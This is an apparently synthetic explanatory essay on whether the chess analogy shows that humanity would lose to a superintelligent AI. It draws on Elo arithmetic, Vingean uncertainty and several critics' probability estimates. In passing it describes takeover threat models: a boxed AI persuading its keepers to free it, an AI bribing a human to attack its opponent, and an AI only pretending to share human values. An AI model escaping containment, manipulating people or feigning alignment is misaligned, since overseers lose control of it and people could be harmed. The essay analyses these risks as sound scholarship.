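# The chess analogy for AI risk: can we expect to be outmatched without being able to say how?

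## The question "how would it beat us?" and the answer from chess

The chess analogy compares humanity facing a much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) to a weak chess player facing a far stronger one. Writers who fear that advanced AI could take control of the world from humans, or kill them, have used it for years, usually to answer the question "how would it beat us?"

A sceptic who hears that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat humanity asks what it would do first, with what equipment, and why nobody would stop it. The reply is that an amateur playing the world chess champion can't say how he will lose either. He can't predict which opening he will misplay or which piece he will lose, because he would avoid those mistakes if he could see them coming. Everyone watching can still correctly predict that he will lose.

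The AI in this exchange is normally a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. The idea predates the analogy. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. But the analogy requires only a large capability gap, or difference in skill between the two sides of a contest. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish does not understand the game better than all humans in every situation, yet it beats them all. An AI might likewise fall short of humans in some fields and still win a fight for control of the future.

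### Two claims in one answer

People use the reply from chess to support two different claims, and often don't notice that there are two.

The no-evidence claim is that our inability to foresee how a stronger system would win is no evidence that we are safe. The defeat claim is the stronger claim that we should expect to lose to such a system. The two are easy to confuse because both are true in chess, where an amateur playing a much stronger opponent can't see the winning moves and will also lose.

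One can be true without the other, as when a man who knows nothing about engines is buying a used car. He looks under the bonnet and finds nothing wrong. That is no evidence that the car is sound, because he would have found nothing wrong with a car that was about to fail. But it is also no reason to conclude that the car will break down on the way home, since most used cars don't. To expect a breakdown, he needs some other reason, such as high mileage, a smell of burning, or a seller in a great hurry.

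So the no-evidence claim can be true even if the defeat claim is false, because removing a reason to feel safe doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect to lose. The chess amateur does have a very good reason to expect to lose, which comes from the results of a great many earlier games, summarized in a numerical rating for each player.

### What a rating gap predicts

That number is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. It measures playing strength, and from two players' ratings anyone can calculate the score to expect when they meet:

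expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and each player's expected score is 1/2. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so the formula gives a player rated 1100 the same expected score against a 1500 as a player rated 2100 against a 2500. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 for a gap of 400, 100 to 1 for 800 and 1,000 to 1 for 1,200.

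For the gap of 800, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 in 100. A gap of roughly that size separates the best human from the best machines. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record at 2882, which gives the program theoretical odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

An ordinary club-level player is in a different position altogether. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports a strength of about 1100 and an estimated rating of 3549 for Stockfish 14. The gap is 2,449 points, the exponent is 2,449/400 = 6.12, and ten to that power is about 1.3 million. The expected score is therefore about 1 in 1.3 million. The same arithmetic for some other pairings:

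| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, 1100 | Chess master, 2200 | 1,100 | about 1 in 560 |
| Amateur, 1100 | Carlsen, 2853 | 1,753 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Amateur, 1100 | Stockfish 14, 3549 | 2,449 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Carlsen at his peak, 2882 | Stockfish, 3700 | 818 | about 1 in 110 |

For readers who don't play chess, another LessWrong post, *Just how good are modern chess computers?*, compares the game to one-on-one football in which the first goal wins, and most people to toddlers playing it.

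These numbers are less exact than they look. An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it isn't the same as the chance of winning. A score of 1 in 100 could mean one win and 99 losses in a hundred games, or two draws and 98 losses. Strong players draw often, so Carlsen's chance of beating the machine is probably much lower than the table suggests.

The formula is also crude at large rating gaps, as titotal acknowledges, and nobody plays 1.3 million games against Stockfish to test it. The blogger suspects that the true chance of winning is much lower, closer to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. titotal jokes that a win against Carlsen would depend less on the ratings than on whether he was drunk. Human champions do have off days of a kind that software doesn't, and the formula doesn't account for this.

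A rating has meaning only within a pool of players who meet each other, directly or through a chain of common opponents. Engines (chess programs) earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and humans earn theirs mostly against humans, so subtracting a human rating from an engine rating treats two scales as one. Estimates of engine ratings also vary. ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* gives 3600 as the level of the machines, which falls between the 3549 and the 3700 above. Using 3700 instead of 3549 in the formula changes the amateur's 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 3.2 million. titotal got the amateur's rating of 1100 by converting ratings from the chess website Lichess, 1200 at blitz and 1600 at the slower "rapid" game, with an online calculator.

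The amateur is right to expect to lose, whether his true chance of winning is one in a million or one in ten million. But his confidence rests on a rating scale that people built from recorded games and have checked against millions more. Humanity and a superintelligence have no recorded games and no common scale, so anyone who uses chess to argue that we would lose needs other grounds for their claims about the capability gap and its consequences.

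### From Vinge's wall to Stockfish

The argument predates the chess analogy. In March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near term. The essay mentions chess only to suggest that tournaments admit mixed teams of humans and computers.

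If Vinge's wall means that nobody can foresee anything about a world with superhuman machines, then failing to foresee a catastrophe shouldn't reassure us, which is the no-evidence claim. But nobody could foresee a defeat either, so the wall undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism.

Vinge did not always take this idea in its strongest form. In a passage on whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asks the reader to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has "little doubt" that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge predicts the escape without saying what the advice would be, which is essentially the chess argument.

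Others disputed that there was a wall hiding the future from us. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, collects some of their replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought we could predict some things with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would largely determine what the world became. The physicist Michael Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that people could make no useful predictions at all. Neither was arguing that humanity would lose, but the claim that it would lose depends on their being right that some prediction is possible, because it is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the wall.

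Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was among the first to work on the risks of superintelligence, introduced the chess version. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a blog post of 24 October 2008 from which Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote of a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". In a companion post published within days, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess the next move, he would try to work out the best one and give the same answer for either man. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he is predicting that Kasparov will win.

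This state of mind later came to be called Vingean uncertainty, although Vinge himself thought the result was unpredictable too. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure of the result. The 2008 post is about what it means to believe that something is intelligent. Its examples are cases in which the writer already knows who is good at what, and none of them is a war between humans and machines.

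Writers on AI risk have since drawn conclusions of quite different strengths from this. Yampolskiy's is pessimistic but falls well short of expecting defeat. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently what an intelligent system will do, even when we know its final goals. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

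Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, went further. According to titotal, who gives no date, Miles compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) to an amateur trying to beat a grandmaster. He reportedly thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". He was both dismissing the request for a method and predicting that humanity would lose.

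The best-known statement of the argument is now the one that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A page on the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, answers "In some respects, but not in every respect." A human who plays Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves but can easily predict the winner. The page extends this pattern to AIs that act in the real world: the smarter they are, the harder it becomes to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward. The prediction about Kasparov and Mr. G concerned two men with known records in a game with known rules, whereas this one is made with the same confidence about a system that nobody has yet encountered, in a contest whose rules nobody has written down.

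### Three positions

There are more than two positions on whether the chess argument applies to AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Miles hold that one can predict defeat without predicting the moves. In their view, sceptics who ask "how?" are asking for something a weaker player could never supply, and the lack of an answer should not lower anybody's expectation of losing.

A second group accepts much of this argument but thinks the analogy shows only that defeat is possible, including by means we can't foresee, without showing how likely it is. One of them, the blogger titotal, is an amateur who has no hope against the chess engine Stockfish on level terms but beats it comfortably when it starts without its queen. titotal argues that skill counts for a lot, but that the victory of brains over brawn is not "obvious", because the two sides may start with very unequal resources.

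The remaining position puts the burden back on whoever predicts that humanity will lose. On this view, they need to describe at least one feasible sequence of steps by which an AI could defeat humanity. They don't have to specify every step, but the sequence has to hold up when somebody knowledgeable tries to refute it. People who hold this position count repeated failure to produce such a sequence as a reason to doubt that one exists.

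## The case for predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Those who predict defeat use Vinge's Principle to explain why they can't predict the moves. Anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger player could play equally well by making the move they expected in each position. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed many entries, applies this principle to Deep Blue. If the programmers at IBM had known in advance where it would move, they could have played as well as it did, and they would have failed to build the better player they wanted.

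The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The principle also assumes that the weaker player thinks unaided. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict each move exactly. That is true, though it would take an impractical amount of time, and a second computer would be faster. But the person would not understand why the moves were good, and would be no better at choosing the next one alone.

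The programmers still knew that the program selected moves in order to win, so they could predict the result of those moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind.

How confidently we can predict defeat depends on the opponent. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Kasparov by 4–2 and won the 1997 rematch by 3.5–2.5, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). Its programmers couldn't have specified its moves in either year. They could have been sure both times that it would beat any one of them, but not that it would beat Kasparov.

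### Where 50.5% and 99.9% come apart

The result of a chess game follows from its moves, so it seems that anyone who is unsure of the moves should be about equally unsure of the result. A small calculation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a club player faces a champion in a position that looks level to her. She thinks he has three likely moves, and she judges his chance of winning after each one, leaving draws aside:

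| Champion's move | Chance that he plays it | His winning chance afterwards, in her judgement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 27.5% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15.0% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| All three | 100% | | 50.5% |

Her estimates therefore give him a 50.5% chance of winning. But she also thinks he will almost certainly win, because he has beaten players of her strength in 999 games out of 1,000. She can't consistently hold both opinions, because probability theory requires his overall chance to equal the weighted average of his chances after each possible move.

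A better guess about his next move wouldn't fix her estimate. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so even if she learned that he would play A, her estimate would rise only to 55%. The mistake must lie in her judgements of the positions, which she made with the same understanding of chess she has when she loses 999 games in 1,000. Those judgements might be a fair forecast if two players of her strength took over the game, but the champion will still be playing.

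The stronger player can profit from the weaker player's errors without a brilliant move. Suppose that each of his moves improves his odds of winning by 19%. From an even position, one such move gives him a 54% chance, a change she would hardly notice. After forty such moves, his odds are 1.19 to the fortieth power, or about 1,050 to 1, which is a 99.9% chance. The 19% figure is invented, but small unnoticed losses can add up in this way. She also helps him, because she picks her moves by her own faulty judgement and so heads for positions that she overrates.

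If she trusts the record, she has to revise her estimates. For the average to reach 99.9%, his winning chance after move C must be at least 99.5%, even though C still looks like his worst move and she still can't find anything wrong with her position.

In a note to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider how one player can outmatch another in a game whose rules everybody knows. They answer that the rules fix a vast structure of possible games, most of which no player, including Stockfish, has ever worked through, and that the stronger player knows more truths about that structure. The weaker player can see the whole board but hasn't worked out all that follows from it, which nobody has time to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are surprised that this isn't a standard idea in computer science.

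### An opponent who is just as hard to predict

Unpredictability alone does not help a player win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer is then exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's.

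White has twenty possible first moves in chess. Someone who knows nothing about the game could give each a probability of 5%, and split the probability equally among the legal moves on every later turn. They could make the same forecast for Deep Blue and for RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random. Yet a child who had learned the game properly would beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

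The club player's list would be better than that, because most of its moves would look reasonable. An opponent who drew moves from it at random might play about as well as she does. Her 50.5% might then be about right, because the opponent would not be picking out the moves whose strength she had failed to see. She would be as uncertain about the next move as she was against the champion, but would have no reason to expect defeat.

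Yudkowsky used the same device in *Expected Creative Surprises*, with himself as the forecaster and Kasparov as the player. He pointed out that the randomized Kasparov would sometimes make terrible moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by advancing the pawn in front of his king's knight. Yudkowsky would give such a move a low probability, but a program that picks moves at random according to his probabilities will eventually play it. The better the forecaster, the less often this happens. If a forecaster always put 100% on Kasparov's actual move, the random player would play exactly like Kasparov, but by Vinge's Principle the forecaster would have to be as good as Kasparov to predict his moves that well.

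In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader doubted that there was anything special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. A pinball's path is hard to calculate too, yet everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole, and the reader asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another reader replied that someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without thinking about goals. To predict that Kasparov will win, a forecaster has to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his choices, and she uses that knowledge of his goal to correct her own judgment of the position.

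A further comment compares Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are inside. The comparison makes the chess example less mysterious by showing that we can often predict the result of a goal-directed process without predicting its steps, even when the process is much simpler than we are. But chess also involves an opponent, and to predict that a process will prevail over people who are working against it, we need to know how capable it is compared with them.

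### When a strong player seems to blunder

A surprising move should shift the forecaster's expectations in opposite directions depending on her opponent. When RandomBlue makes a move that she thought very unlikely, its random choice was probably a bad one, and she can expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes the same move, she should expect to do worse than she had thought, because the program rated that move above all the others, including the one she considered best. Her favourite may have had a flaw, but the odd move had to beat every alternative, so it is more likely that the move is stronger than it looks.

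Professional Go players expected a strong opponent to build a visible early lead in territory, so when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo didn't, they thought it was making mistakes. According to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, AlphaGo's objective was to win the game, which didn't require an early lead. AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but the professionals couldn't tell which of its moves fell short. The commentary compares them to an investor who knows that share prices will make big moves but can't predict in which direction.

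How far to revise an opinion after a puzzling move depends on how often the opponent blunders compared with how often he finds something too deep to follow. Suppose a player gives up his queen for no visible reason. If he is a master who does this by mistake once in 10,000 moves and for a good but obscure reason once in 200, the odds are 50 to 1 that he knows what he is doing. If he is a beginner who does it by mistake once in 20 moves and for a good reason once in 10,000, the odds are 500 to 1 that he has blundered, even if the position on the board is the same.

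Deference to a stronger player has limits. If the club player sees a checkmate in one move, she can verify that her opponent has no legal way out, so his reputation no longer matters. He has made a mistake and she should take the win. A strange sacrifice is also weaker evidence of a good plan when the player making it was already losing than when he had several good moves to choose from, since a losing player may be gambling. And between players of similar strength, a startling move is little evidence of who will win. In 2003 the program Deep Junior made a widely discussed bishop sacrifice against Kasparov, and their six-game match finished 3–3.

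Much of the disagreement about AI concerns how often human defenders would be in the position of the player who sees a mate in one. That player can check every possible reply, so she doesn't need to defer to a cleverer opponent. A defender who has only a general impression that her defences look sound is relying on the kind of judgement that gave the champion 50.5%.

### Moves that the weaker side wouldn't recognize

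Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A top chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easy for him to contain in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. The important question for AI risk is whether a system would be uncontainable in the wider world.

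An agent is usually uncontainable because it is more intelligent than we are, but there are other reasons. An AI that is less competent than we are overall might still surprise us by searching among options that humans rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description, so collecting them doesn't show that we have met a stronger player.

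He also considers, with a joking example, how a very simple game might constrain a very intelligent opponent. A machine that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw with a competent human, unless it can use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. Every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world, so the other side may be able to do things that aren't among the legal moves.

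Even so, a loss at chess is much easier to understand than a loss to an opponent with what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An amateur who has lost to a master can go through the game afterwards and, with some help, see why the moves worked, because he knew all the rules from the start. A strongly uncontainable opponent relies on facts that the losing side doesn't know, so the losers wouldn't recognize the winning plan as a good one even if someone showed it to them in advance.

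The standard example is an air conditioner. In *Strong uncontainability*, somebody from the tenth century has to say how a person in the twentieth might cool a house. He understands the problem and suggests sensible solutions, such as building where the weather is cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if he imagined the exact blueprint, he wouldn't expect the device to cool anything until somebody told him how pressure affects temperature.

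If a superintelligence had a plan of this kind, a sceptic could read a complete description of it and remain unconvinced. The example therefore helps people who predict defeat, but it goes beyond the chess analogy, because no chess engine has ever won by discovering a new rule of chess. Support for strong uncontainability has to come from science and history, and Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides.

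Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the ways people have found to exploit it often came as a surprise, so there are probably more to find. Similarly, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both were the same species. It would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of the universe.

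Some subjects, however, are well enough understood to rule things out. We know chemistry and its underlying physics well enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. There is a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel. If undiscovered physics allowed it, it would be even harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe (the Fermi paradox).

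These considerations apply more strongly to an attack that relied on manipulating people, whom we understand least, than to one that needed new chemistry, where our knowledge has held up under a great deal of testing. The air conditioner example also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a very large number of people ran experiments over the thousand years between the tenth century and the twentieth. An AI would also have to acquire the facts we don't know, and the example doesn't show how long that would take.

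### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them accurately could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

Yampolskiy's argument is a more formal version of Vinge's Principle and has the same weakness. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast computer could predict its decisions without being as smart as it is. The conclusion is also limited, since a person who can't predict every action may still predict some of them. A weak player who has just captured Stockfish's queen can often guess that it will recapture. Yampolskiy accepts that a statistical forecast may do better than chance.

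He relies on experience to predict who would win, since the proof doesn't address that. The developers of Deep Blue, of IBM's quiz-playing Watson and of DeepMind's AlphaZero didn't know what their systems would decide at each turn. They could predict only that the system would try to win, and it did win. He says AGI developers are "in exactly the same situation", because they may know their system's ultimate goal without knowing its plan.

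Yampolskiy points out at least one difference between chess and most real cases. In most real cases, he writes, people may not know the overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as making the world better. Deep Blue's developers did not have this problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate.

### The player who denies the gap

Yudkowsky also makes the case in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, believes he belongs to the "top tier" of chess, where nobody is really better than anybody else. When an International Master named Mr. Assi visits, Humman puts his chances against him at 40%. A young woman named Tessa tells Humman that a 40% chance against a 2400 player would require a rating of 2330, and offers him a bet at three to one. If he believed his estimate, he should stake a fifth of everything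 he owns, but he declines to bet.

Humman loses while Assi edits an essay and plays two other people at the same time. He thinks he put up a good fight. He didn't realize he was losing until his last rook was gone, and he blames luck because he thinks he couldn't have seen it coming. In fact, Assi had been ignoring his many weaknesses so that the game would last long enough to teach him something. Assi thinks Humman makes the same mistake as the club player, arranging pieces in ways that look strong now with no feeling for where the board will be in five or fifteen moves.

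Humman then argues that nobody can be truly better than he is, because a better player would need some "miracle move" that he didn't know was possible. When Tessa asks whether a master might have insights that he lacks, he can't think of any. She asks him to picture every possible position, each with an arrow showing whose move would be better and by how much. Some arrows would point toward Humman, but about ninety percent would point toward Mr. Neumann, the town's best player. That is why a single rating can predict results without capturing every part of a player's skill.

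Humman makes the same argument about superintelligence. He says that a species with language and abstract thought has reached the top, so nothing can be smarter than a human. Tessa answers that arguments of this type would also prove that a human is no smarter than a squirrel. The width of a woman's hips limits the size of the human brain, she says, and the brain has to run on about twenty watts. A machine could be the size of a large building, read the whole scientific literature in an hour and work as a thousand copies that share their memories. She adds that it wouldn't need to beat every human at every mental contest to take over the world.

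This is an effective reply to people who deny that a large capability gap is possible, but few of the more careful critics hold Humman's position. titotal, for example, fully accepts that Stockfish is the better player. Such a critic could use something Assi says when he turns down Humman's offer to form a team. Assi says Humman must know many things that Assi doesn't, "but not in the realm of chess". In Assi's view, chess is a smaller universe than the Earth, and in a small universe one player can simply be better than another.

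### What entitles anyone to the prediction

*Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of what such a prediction requires. Yudkowsky is visiting a strange city, and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he is so sure they will reach the airport that he is relying on it to catch his flight. He says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the plane, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough to drive in it. If any of these were false, his confidence would be misplaced, however clever the friend was in other ways.

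In chess, we have unusually good grounds for predicting defeat without predicting the moves. We know the opponent's goal, because the rules define winning and he is trying to win. We know his ability from his record of wins, and because the rules stay the same, the next game will require the same skill. We wouldn't know any of these things in the same way about a first superintelligence, but people who predict defeat have an answer to each difference.

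They concede that we might not know an AI's final goal, but they appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring energy and resources. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. We might have no idea what it was for, but if we found superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried power efficiently and conclude that an intelligence had built the machine for some purpose. Similarly, we may be more certain of an agent's strategies than of its final goals. Yampolskiy goes further and calls these intermediate goals universal among sufficiently intelligent agents. The argument still needs the premise that such a system would pursue its goals against us, which is already part of the chess analogy because chess players are opponents.

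A superintelligence's missing track record is harder to replace. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post wrote that Kasparov's track record shows he can defeat ordinary masters, and "knowing that he can, we can predict that he will." Without such a record for a superintelligence, those who expect defeat rely partly on its definition, which implies better planning, persuasion and research, the skills they expect to decide the conflict. They also extrapolate from other gaps, between humans and chimpanzees or between one century and another, and from machines that already outplay us in particular games.

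This is a reasonable argument about a system that fits the definition, but it doesn't establish whether the first system to try would fit it. Before the 1997 rematch, for example, Deep Blue had lost its only match against Kasparov, so observers had to estimate how much the machine had improved. They had a rating system, a fixed game and the previous match to help them.

People who predict our defeat accept that the world has no fixed rules, and they think this makes our position worse. A simple game protects the weaker side, which is why nobody who has learned how to play noughts and crosses loses at it. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* argues that someone who had memorized the entire tree of possible chess games could be certain of not losing, but that nobody can do this, and that a real conflict between humans and AI would probably also be too complex for such certainty. On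 this view, each additional option open to the players gives the more intelligent side another chance to find something the other side overlooked.

The real world allows a wider contest than chess does. This is a good reason to distrust our own list of an AI's options, but a weaker reason to expect the smarter side to win, because factors other than intelligence also affect the outcome.

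## The case that the analogy shows possibility, not likelihood

Critics of the chess analogy object that it assumes a large capability gap, opposed aims and a contest that both sides must play to the end. An amateur who plays Stockfish already knows that all three conditions hold in his game. For AI, the critics say, the analogy shows only what would follow if they held.

A critic can therefore agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote about Kasparov, including Vingean uncertainty (being surer of a smarter agent's success than of its moves), and still think that humanity will probably never be in the position of the amateur playing him. Chess shows that humanity could lose, because it might end up in that position. How likely that is depends on what AI researchers manage to build, what goals those systems develop and what people do about it, and we can't learn any of this from chess.

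### Two estimates that agree about chess

We can write the chance of defeat as a product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

chance of defeat = P(a large gap arises) × P(the system's aims oppose ours) × P(a decisive contest takes place) × P(the gap decides it)

Suppose two people fill in the numbers as follows. Both sets are invented for illustration.

| | First person | Second person |
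|---|---|---|
| A large capability gap arises | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The system's aims oppose ours | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A decisive contest takes place | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The gap decides the contest | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of defeat | about 5% | about 72% |

They agree about chess, but the chess analogy bears only on whether the gap in ability would decide the contest. It is compatible with both of their estimates, and improving it would hardly change either. If they both became certain that the stronger side always wins, raising 0.99 to 1, the first estimate would still be about 5% and the second would rise from 72% to 73%.

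The probabilities have to be conditional, or people will count the same doubt twice. Someone who finds a war between humans and machines far-fetched might put its chance at 5%. But much of that doubt is probably about whether anyone will build such a machine or whether it would be hostile, and the earlier estimates already account for that. This person should estimate how likely a contest is if a hostile and far more capable system already exists, and might then say 80%.

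Very high and very low estimates both require a lot of confidence. If the chance that the gap decides the contest is 99%, the other three probabilities must each be about 22% for an overall estimate of 1%, and about 98.6% for an estimate of 95%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. To reach that figure by this calculation, all four probabilities would have to be about 99.9%. Kraus calls such confidence premature.

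A sceptic can also abuse the method, since anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is reasonable to object that the case for AI danger depends on many assumptions, each of which might fail or take a very long time to come true. The danger might then be a century away, by which time people might know how to deal with it. But he finds it hard to choose probabilities that don't leave at least a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within the next decade.

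Alexander estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 25%. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, would say about 95–99%. Yet he too expects a superintelligence to "run circles around us", so they must disagree mainly about something other than who would win.

### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A woman sees a vase that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the potter then tells her that it is white, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that her conclusion is false. If she learns instead that a red lamp is lighting the room, she has an undercutting defeater. The vase's appearance no longer supports her conclusion, but the lamp is no reason to think that the vase is white, because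 a red vase would look red under it too. She is left with whatever she had reason to believe about the vase's colour before she saw it.

The chess analogy challenges a sceptic who concludes that an AI has no way to defeat humanity because he can't see one. A club player facing a master can't see how she will lose either. If the sceptic's search for methods was as hopeless as hers, he should give up that inference and return to the estimate he held before he searched, whether that was 5% or 72%. The analogy doesn't provide a probability of defeat to replace that estimate.

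The analogy seems to prove more than possibility because the chess amateur usually has a rebutting defeater as well. The record of results behind the ratings gives him direct evidence that he will lose. Suppose instead that he plays a stranger whose record he doesn't know. After a few quiet moves he sees no threat, but he knows that he wouldn't see a master's threats, so he can't conclude that he is safe. He also can't conclude that he is losing without knowing what share of the strangers who come to the club are masters.

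### Whether there will be such an opponent

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who works on the research project AI Impacts, looks for gaps in the usual argument for AI risk. She divides the argument into three claims, which are that superhuman AI would pursue goals, that those goals would be terrible for us, and that the AI would be powerful enough to take control. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if that gap turned out to matter. She thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled, though she doesn't know with what.

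Several of her doubts are about the size of the capability gap. She argues that AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, and that these people keep getting more capable too. An independent AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator. AI can also help to build better AI, but technology has long helped people to improve technology, and such a feedback loop can run at any speed.

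The philosopher Will MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He gives this estimate in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post that answers his criticisms of the book. He also gives a 10–20% probability there to a much larger acceleration, and puts the overall existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what one counts.

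Even a small gap in intelligence might be dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent if there were enough of it, such as millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons. This makes a dangerous situation more likely to arise, but also makes it less like chess. If no single system is much cleverer than its human opponents, Stockfish's record is no reason to put the chance of losing at 0.99.

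Before asking whether the system's aims would oppose ours, Grace asks whether it would have aims in the required sense. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably produce a tidy house, but it would not look for surprising new ways to do so and would have no reason to acquire a mining company. She suggests that buyers might prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

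She wrote this in August 2022, when she could imagine demand staying mostly with systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output. That part of her argument has not held up well. Kraus points out that businesses are now trying to build agents that pursue goals on their own, because such agents might be useful and profitable. But an agent that books flights all day may still have no goals beyond booking them.

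Another review, Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added evidence against his own view from a report by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers told models grading transcripts that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the author, and the models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time. When the models were told that a positive judgement would lead to punishment, the figure dropped to 3%. The grades evidently depended on what would happen to the author, which looks something like wanting. But the models seemed to want to spare somebody, so the result is little evidence about whether an AI's aims would oppose ours.

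Even a system with goals of its own might have harmless ones. Grace doubts that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic, and she compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs trained on photographs almost never do. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single element, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Grace thinks people make that kind of mistake when they write their values down from memory. She acknowledges that her comparison doesn't rule out a system that learns what we want and only pretends to want it too.

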